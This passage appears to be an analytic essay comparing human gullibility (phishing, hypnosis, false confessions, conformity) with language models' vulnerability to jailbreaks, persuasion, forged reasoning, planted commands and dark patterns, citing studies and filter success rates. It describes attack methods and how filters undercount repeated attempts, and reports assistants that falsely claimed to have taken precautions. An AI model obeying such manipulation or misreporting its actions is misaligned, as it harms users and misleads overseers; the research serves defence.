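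Herley's explanation is that replies cost the scammer money. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but each person who answers needs a long correspondence, and most of them will back out before paying. If *C* is the cost of corresponding with someone who never pays and *G* is the net gain from someone who does, answering everyone is profitable only when

share of repliers who eventually pay > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

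Suppose that *C* is $20 and *G* is $2,000, so the scammer needs about 1% of repliers to pay.

| Email | Replies | People who pay | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 1,000 | 5 | −$9,900 |
| Absurd | 100 | 3 | $4,060 |

The believable email finds more victims but loses money. The absurd one puts off nearly everyone who would have become suspicious later, leaving the scammer with the most promising targets. Herley's mathematical model explains a choice that otherwise looks stupid, though he had no scammers' accounts to test it against.

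In the same model, differences between people protect them. In one of Herley's examples, everyone who is vulnerable falls for the same trick. If the same number of people were divided among 20 different tricks, the scammer would successfully attack only about a seventeenth as many, because each trick would work on too few people to be worth pursuing widely. Copies of a language model have no such variety. Attempts on them also take little effort, so an attacker has less need to choose targets carefully. Human targets may lose some of this protection if scammers use language models to handle the correspondence, because a lower *C* would make believable emails profitable.

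### A person who could be reset

A thought experiment can separate the effect of the attacker's position from that of the target's mind. In it, a fraudster has a computer copy of a careful bookkeeper's mind and can restore it to the same moment after every failed attempt. He calls about a forged invoice, and she refuses to pay. He resets her, changes his story and calls again. She has no memory of earlier calls, but he remembers which details made her hesitate. If each new story has a 1% chance of fooling her, he will almost certainly succeed within 500 calls. He can then try the successful story on other copies of her, or on the original woman.

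She would look extremely gullible, although her judgement would be unchanged. Most people would probably look just as gullible under these conditions. In the San Diego phishing experiment, more than half of the employees eventually clicked on a phishing link, even though they could remember the earlier emails.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines a society of brain emulations, hypothetical software copies of human brains, and treats the theft of a mind as a serious threat. Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg argued in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that the risks of emulation depend heavily on whether the computers running the copies can be kept secure. An attacker with a stolen copy could experiment on it in private, as anyone can already do with an open-weight language model.

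The short story "Lena" (2021), by qntm, is written as an encyclopedia article about the first human brain scan that can run on a computer. The scan spreads beyond its owner's control, and each new copy wakes up with the same memories and the same good mood. The operators know from long experience what the copies will do willingly, while each copy knows nothing of what happened to the others. The story is fiction and is not evidence about persuasion, but it illustrates how one-sided the learning would be.

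Resetting someone's memory after each failed attempt can turn a small chance of success into a larger one, but it doesn't help if no attempt could work. Some false story would probably get the bookkeeper to pay an invoice, because paying invoices is her job. There may be no story that would get her to help poison a stranger, however many times the fraudster tries.

Repetition also does little to explain attacks that usually work on the first try, such as forged reasoning that gives absurd grounds for complying. Attackers may have needed many earlier trials to find the right style, but the bookkeeper would presumably still reject an absurd argument on the five-hundredth call.

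### Memory, suspicion and filters

People who have already seen a scam email several times tend to ignore it, as Herley points out, and others look it up or ask their family. But memory does not always help. Herley suggests that people who have lost money to one scam may be more likely to fall for another that offers to recover the money.

Asking someone else may be the more dependable protection. Schneier (2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, imagines a customer telling a drive-through worker to hand over the money in the till. The worker can say he needs to ask his boss, whereas a language model "will just make the call". In Mount Washington, Summers asked her manager only after more than three hours.

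Developers have built rough equivalents of that second opinion. In Anthropic's browser products, one filter inspects incoming material for planted instructions, and another checks each action before the model takes it. With both filters on, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios.

Filters can look more effective than they are if researchers measure only the success rate per attempt. In the test with Gray Swan's stronger attacker, a filter on incoming material cut the attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% of attempts to 12.80%. But the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the filter.

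A second opinion also helps only if it comes from someone harder to fool. In the unfiltered version of that test, attacks succeeded only against the older Opus 4.8, which took over when a separate filter detected cybersecurity content. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

A person can also hang up on a suspicious caller. The nearest equivalent for a model is often an account ban, which limits how many attempts one customer can make. But an attacker may open another account, and a ban does not stop someone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

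Identical copies give the defender one advantage, because a single repair can protect all of them. For example, the classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon finding protected every copy of Fable 5. The hospital employees in San Diego each had to learn about phishing separately, and their training helped very little. But the developer has to know about an attack before it can make such a repair, and an attacker who practises in private gives no warning.

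## Amplified human weakness or a different kind of failure

Almost any target would look gullible if attackers could try repeatedly and had identical copies of it, but that does not explain why some attacks work on the first try. The four human cases and the five model cases also differ in other ways.

| Case | What the target did | Share that gave way | Time or effort | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
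| Hypnosis | Threw "acid" at an assistant, believing it was safe | 5 of 6 hypnotised; 6 of 6 pretending | One session | Most refused the next day |
| Cult workshops | Joined a new religion and came to believe in it | Under 10% of guests; no control group | Days to weeks | Under 4% of guests remained after two years |
| Interrogation | Signed a false confession, which some came to believe | 43% of innocent students under two tactics; 6% under neither | Minutes in the laboratory, hours with police | Some retracted at once; a few believed it for decades |
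| Telephone hoax | Searched or abused an employee; one man apparently judged it wrong even then | Unknown, as nobody counted failed calls | Over three hours in one case | Ended when a manager exposed the lie |
| Role-play | Answered questions the model normally refused | 65–89%; 0.5–4.5% when asked plainly | One prompt | Faded in one test after ordinary questions |
| Many examples | The same | Claude 2.0: no effect from 5 examples, consistent effect from 256 | Hundreds of examples | Only while the text is in the context |
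| Persuasion | Helped to make a regulated drug | 51.3%; 35.3% without persuasion | One or two messages | Only while the text is in the context |
| Mistaken source | Answered questions the model normally refused | About 60%; at most 4% when asked plainly | One message | Only while the text is in the context |
| Irrelevant wording | Reversed its answer to a harmless question | One model went from 94% "no" to 99.93% "yes" | One short story, after a long search | Only while the text is in the context |

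These rates do not show whether people or models are more susceptible, because the tasks differ and researchers often chose requests that would make an effect visible. It is more informative to compare what produced the behaviour. The people mostly had a reason to act, even if it was a bad one. They thought the experimenter had made the acid safe, wanted the questioning to stop, or believed that a policeman was on the line. Some of the models had no comparable reason. Ye and colleagues found that forged reasoning worked almost as well when it was absurd, and Boix-Adsera and Tessler reversed a moral judgement with paraphrases that had no bearing on it. Persuasion looks the most human of the five attacks on models, because it moderately raised an already substantial compliance rate.

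### Human habits and automatic minds

Meincke and colleagues, who include Cialdini, trace the effect of persuasion to social habits that models learn from human text and human raters. They call the weakness "sociological, not technical", and take similar results from three companies' models as a sign that it is a general property of language models. They also expect that models will keep learning to recognise persuasion tactics and that persuaders will keep making them subtler.

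The agreement between companies fits this theory, but the largest effect, from commitment, also fits a simpler one, in which the models just continued the pattern of their previous answer. In people, the foot-in-the-door technique tends to fail when the same person makes the second request immediately after the first.

*Automatic minds* (Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani, 2025) compares hypnotised people with language models and finds a similarity in how they process information. It draws on Norman and Shallice's theory of mental control, in which routine responses compete, the strongest wins, and a supervisory system steps in when the situation is new. The paper argues that hypnosis weakens the supervisory system and that language models never had one. Hypnotised people and models therefore both complete patterns fluently without checking them, and depend heavily on the immediate cue. A hypnotised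 person may invent a plausible reason for a suggested act, much as a model may state an invented fact with confidence.

The resemblance between a hypnotised person and a jailbroken language model is functional, not literal. The hypnotised person still has feelings, a sense of self and a lifetime of memories, and learned about the world by living in it.

In their comparison, Riva and colleagues also claim that hypnotic suggestions can override a person's moral goals, but the experiments do not support this. In Orne and Evans' study, the simulators attempted the same tasks as the hypnotised participants, and nearly everyone felt safe, so the acts gave no evidence that hypnosis had overcome a moral objection. The research that Riva and colleagues cite on conflicting goals used the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Hypnosis made the habit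 of reading the word interfere more, but we can learn little from this about a conflict between a suggestion and a person's conscience.

Riva and colleagues also draw on cold control theory, but that theory holds that hypnotised people still act on their own intentions. Their reasons for refusing should therefore still matter. A jailbreak gets a model to do something it otherwise reliably refuses, and nobody has shown that hypnosis can get a person to do the same.

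The claim that models cannot deliberate is also less convincing now than when it was made. Riva and colleagues argue that even written, step-by-step reasoning is automatic, because each step comes from pattern matching. In a summary for 360info, Riva describes models as having no capacity for independent reasoning. But brain cells also work automatically, and that doesn't mean people can't deliberate. Deliberation depends on whether the intermediate steps change the outcome.

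Language models do use their own reasoning. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports that asking 12 open-weight models to reason before answering reduced how often they followed a mistaken majority from 13.3% to 6.7%. Forged reasoning is also evidence, because it could hardly work if models ignored their own reasoning. The idea of weak monitoring is more plausible, since a model that checked its conclusions properly would not accept a green shirt as grounds for helping with a crime.

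### The drive-through worker

Schneier and his co-author Barath Raghavan think people resist tricks better because they understand their situation in several ways at once. A worker at a drive-through window has instincts about what is normal, remembers who has proved trustworthy, and knows the workplace rules on approvals. He judges a request by all of these and by what he can see and hear, and if something feels wrong, he stops and thinks again. A swindler who arrived with a camera crew and claimed to be filming a commercial would probably still leave without the money.

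According to Schneier and Raghavan, a model reduces all of this to similarities between pieces of text. A model asked whether a restaurant worker should hand a customer all the money will answer no. But when given the worker's job, it may be unable to distinguish a real restaurant from an exercise. Developers also train models mainly for ordinary cases rather than the unusual ones a swindler looks for. Schneier and Raghavan leave open how much of the problem is inherent in language models and how much comes from training.

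They conclude that models are far more gullible than people, and fall for flattery, groupthink and false urgency that "wouldn't fool a third-grader". Their essay also mentions a good counterexample, the strip-search caller. The managers he fooled had instincts, colleagues and, at McDonald's, a written rule against searches. Bradley and Simms stopped and thought again, so people do have a reflex to reconsider, but Summers was slow to check the story. Asch's university students also fell for groupthink in more than a third of the misleading rounds.

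The claim is too strong for newer models as well. In Meincke and colleagues' tests, flattery and urgency each raised compliance by less than 10 percentage points. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models as personal assistants with access to simulated bank accounts, messages and contacts. Another model played a swindler who might pose as someone the user trusted, ask for $50 for parking, and work up to a $3,000 deposit for surgery. On the Chinese version of the test, the swindler got money or secrets from GPT-6 in 16.9% of tasks and from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, in 84.3%. On the English version, which did not include GPT-6, the other models' rates ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%.

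This test had no human participants, so it does not show whether GPT-6 is more gullible than a person. But the way the assistants failed fits Schneier and Raghavan's account. Every model took fewer than 32% of its chances to check the swindler's claims. Some also falsely reported taking a precaution, such as calling the police.

Suspicion alone does not solve this problem. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two AI agents received an email saying that their owners' accounts had been compromised. Both immediately called it a trick and refused to act, without seriously considering that it might be true. A sensible employee would have telephoned the owner, but the agents could check people's identities only through the same platforms that might have been compromised.

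### People and models on the same tests

Direct comparisons are rare, but two teams have tested people and AI agents on dark patterns, which are deceptive designs that steer users towards choices they would not otherwise make. For example, a website might preselect an expensive delivery option. *SusBench* (2025) added dark patterns to real shopping and service websites and gave the same kinds of task to 29 people and five agents. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) used 600 dark patterns on artificial websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones.

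Other researchers have given models a version of Asch's experiment and compared the results with published figures for people. Soffer and colleagues showed each model seven identical wrong answers per question. The nine kinds of question included line judgements, science and logic. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, used Asch's line task with five scripted participants and identified the experiment to the models in only half the trials.

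| Test | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Fell for a dark pattern (*SusBench*) | 32.5% | 31.7–37.6% |
| Fell for a dark pattern (Cuvin and colleagues, artificial websites) | 31.0% | 59.6–78.5% |
| Followed a mistaken majority (Soffer and colleagues) | 32% | 13.3% |
| Followed a mistaken majority, experiment not named (Bose) | About 37% | 0% |
| Followed a mistaken majority, experiment named (Bose) | About 37% | 0%, 0.4% and 83.3% |

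Models therefore look about as gullible as people, twice as gullible or much less gullible, depending on the test. People fell for dark patterns at almost the same rate in both studies, but GPT-5 fell for 31.7% of them in one and 70.8% in the other. False claims about a product's popularity almost never fooled GPT-5 in *SusBench*, but in Cuvin and colleagues' test they fooled it 88.6% of the time and people 17.7% of the time.

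Part of the gap may come from how Cuvin and colleagues made their artificial tricks. A program made each trick harder based on how an agent did on the task, which could favour tricks that fool agents. But on copies of real websites, where the tricks were not adjusted this way, dark patterns still fooled agents 55.0% to 71.4% of the time, compared with 33.4% for people. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer also did worse, so reasoning does not protect against every kind of manipulation.

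Even in *SusBench*, where the totals matched, people and agents did not always fail for the same reason. Hidden charges, preselected options and confusing wording were the hardest tricks for both. People said they often clicked by reflex without reading. The agents' mistakes depended partly on how their software presented the page. Those that received a labelled list of buttons avoided 93% to 100% of deceptive pop-ups, while those that saw only a screenshot avoided 65.5%. The screenshot agents did better with advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons, because the labelled list could leave out the small word "Advertisement".

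Group pressure also seems to affect models differently from people. The students in Asch's experiments conformed much less when a single ally gave the right answer. In Soffer and colleagues' experiments, when the mistaken majority belonged to the model's own group, an ally from that group made no difference to how often the model followed the majority (16.4% with the ally, 16.7% without). An ally from a rival group raised the rate to 21.4%.

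Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, found that six current models followed others mainly when their answer was plausible. Each model filled a gap in a sentence 100 times, then chose between words after reading that other participants had all picked the one it had chosen less often. If the model sometimes chose that word by itself, reading that ten others had picked it raised the word's share of the model's choices by an average of 49 percentage points. If the word gave the sentence a very different meaning, the others' answers had no effect.

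The models seem to have used the group's answers as evidence when the correct answer was uncertain, whereas some of Asch's students conformed only to avoid standing out. This would explain why Bose's models ignored the group when nobody had named the experiment, since the correct line was obvious.

Evidence is mixed on whether language models respond to authority as people do. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that agents given a lower status complied more with unsafe requests, as people do. But in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), eight models conformed to a stated norm about as much when a few people had mentioned it casually as when an executive had ordered it, with average rates between 80% and 88% at every level of authority. Obedience in Milgram's experiments varied much more with who gave the orders and how.

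Gudjonsson's suggestibility scales would work well as a matched test, because a person and a model could be given the same story and the same misleading questions. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes a similar test for models, with questioners who vary in confidence, status and urgency and who keep disagreeing. That test would still need a human comparison group.

### Acting out a weakness

A model can behave like a person under pressure because it has learned how such people behave. When Bose told gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, that it was taking part in a replication of Asch's experiment, it followed the group more than twice as often as people do. It sometimes stated the correct length of the line and then gave the group's answer. It had apparently learned what participants in that experiment are supposed to do, although Bose notes that the experiment's name may also have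 worked as an instruction.

Orne's simulators did something similar after watching just one hypnotised person. A language model's training data describes a great many people giving in to flattery, authority and their friends, so the model has far more examples to draw on.

Some experiments measure this kind of imitation directly. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) had a model simulate Milgram's participants and compared where they stopped with the original results. A close match would show that the model can predict people's behavior, but not that it would obey such orders itself. *Assessing Social Alignment* (2024) assigned personalities to models in a Milgram-style test. The most agreeable version of GPT-4o withdrew at level 5.5 on average, and the least agreeable at level 33.9. Perhaps the model treated "agreeable" as meaning kind to the victim, though the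 word could equally mean obliging to the experimenter.

Models may also imitate people's initial behaviour but not the way it changes over time. In a public goods game, each player decides how much money to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. People usually give less as the game goes on. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that eight of eleven models were close to people in the first round, but none were close by the last round.

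One way to detect imitation is to keep the structure of a famous experiment and change its surface details. Bose replaced the lines in Asch's conformity experiment with strings of invented symbols. When the prompt named the experiment and asked for warmth and cooperation, Llama 3.3 70B followed the group 46.2% of the time on the original task but only 3.8% of the time on the new one. It was probably recalling the famous result on the original task. The rate for gpt-oss-120B fell only from 96.7% to 85.8%, which suggests a more general tendency to follow the group.

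A general habit of this kind is hard to distinguish from a real weakness. People also learn many of their social habits by copying others. If a model gives someone a drug recipe because a character in its position would, the recipe is just as dangerous.

### Three meanings of "the same weakness"

Saying that models and people share a weakness could mean that the same inputs work on both, that the same internal process fails in both, or that the same remedy helps both.

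The best-supported similarity between people and models is that some of the same inputs influence both. Appeals to authority, liking and social proof work on both, as do a swindler's requests and some deceptive web pages. Examples set by others can also influence both, though a model may need one example or hundreds, depending on the task. The comparison is weaker for role-play, because most of the coached guards in the Stanford prison experiment apparently did not abuse prisoners. Absurd forged reasoning and stacked paraphrases have no established human counterpart, although nobody has searched for such cues in people as thoroughly as in models.

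There is much less evidence that the same process fails in people and models. The closest match is confusion about where information came from, though people mostly make this mistake about memories, while models make it about text they are reading at the time. For most of the other attacks, researchers have compared only behaviour, and the reactions to allies and implausible answers suggest different causes.

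A single model can also have more than one kind of weakness. He and colleagues repeated their test with commands inserted in the swindler's messages, such as an order to ignore safety rules. The success rate rose from 18.1% to 68.8% against GPT-5.4 but fell from 35.0% to 15.6% against Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers take this as a sign that resisting a swindler and resisting a technical attack are separate abilities.

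Some remedies help both people and models, especially an independent check by someone the attacker does not control. Others work much better on one than the other. A safety instruction cut the swindler's success against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6%, whereas phishing training barely helped the hospital employees in San Diego. However, the instructed model still failed 45.0% of the time against planted commands. Schneier and Raghavan mention that the developer Simon Willison clears a model's context when it gets on the wrong track. No one can do that for a suspect after a night of questioning, though sleep might help the suspect and would not help a model.

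### What this implies about values

If jailbreaks only exploited human weaknesses in an extreme form, we could expect models to hold values much as people do and to abandon them under similar pressure. The evidence only partly supports this. Models have learned much about what people consider right, and the better ones often act on it when someone tries to manipulate them. In one experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 reported a faulty test every time, even after seeing a teammate get away with cheating.

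But some models' refusals depend on things unrelated to right and wrong. Bradley refused because of what the caller asked him to do to Ogborn, and he would presumably still have refused if the caller had used shorter sentences. If a model refuses a request but complies when the style of the surrounding text changes, its refusal cannot have depended only on the harm the request would cause.

That does not show that the model has no values. People's conduct also depends on their circumstances, as Milgram found, and an exhausted suspect who signs a false confession has not stopped caring about the truth. But we have some idea of which circumstances are dangerous for people, such as fear, exhaustion, isolation and orders from someone they trust. For models, the list also includes sentence structure, page layout and the order of examples, and it varies from one model to the next. Good behaviour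 in ordinary conversations is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave in strange ones than it would be for a person.
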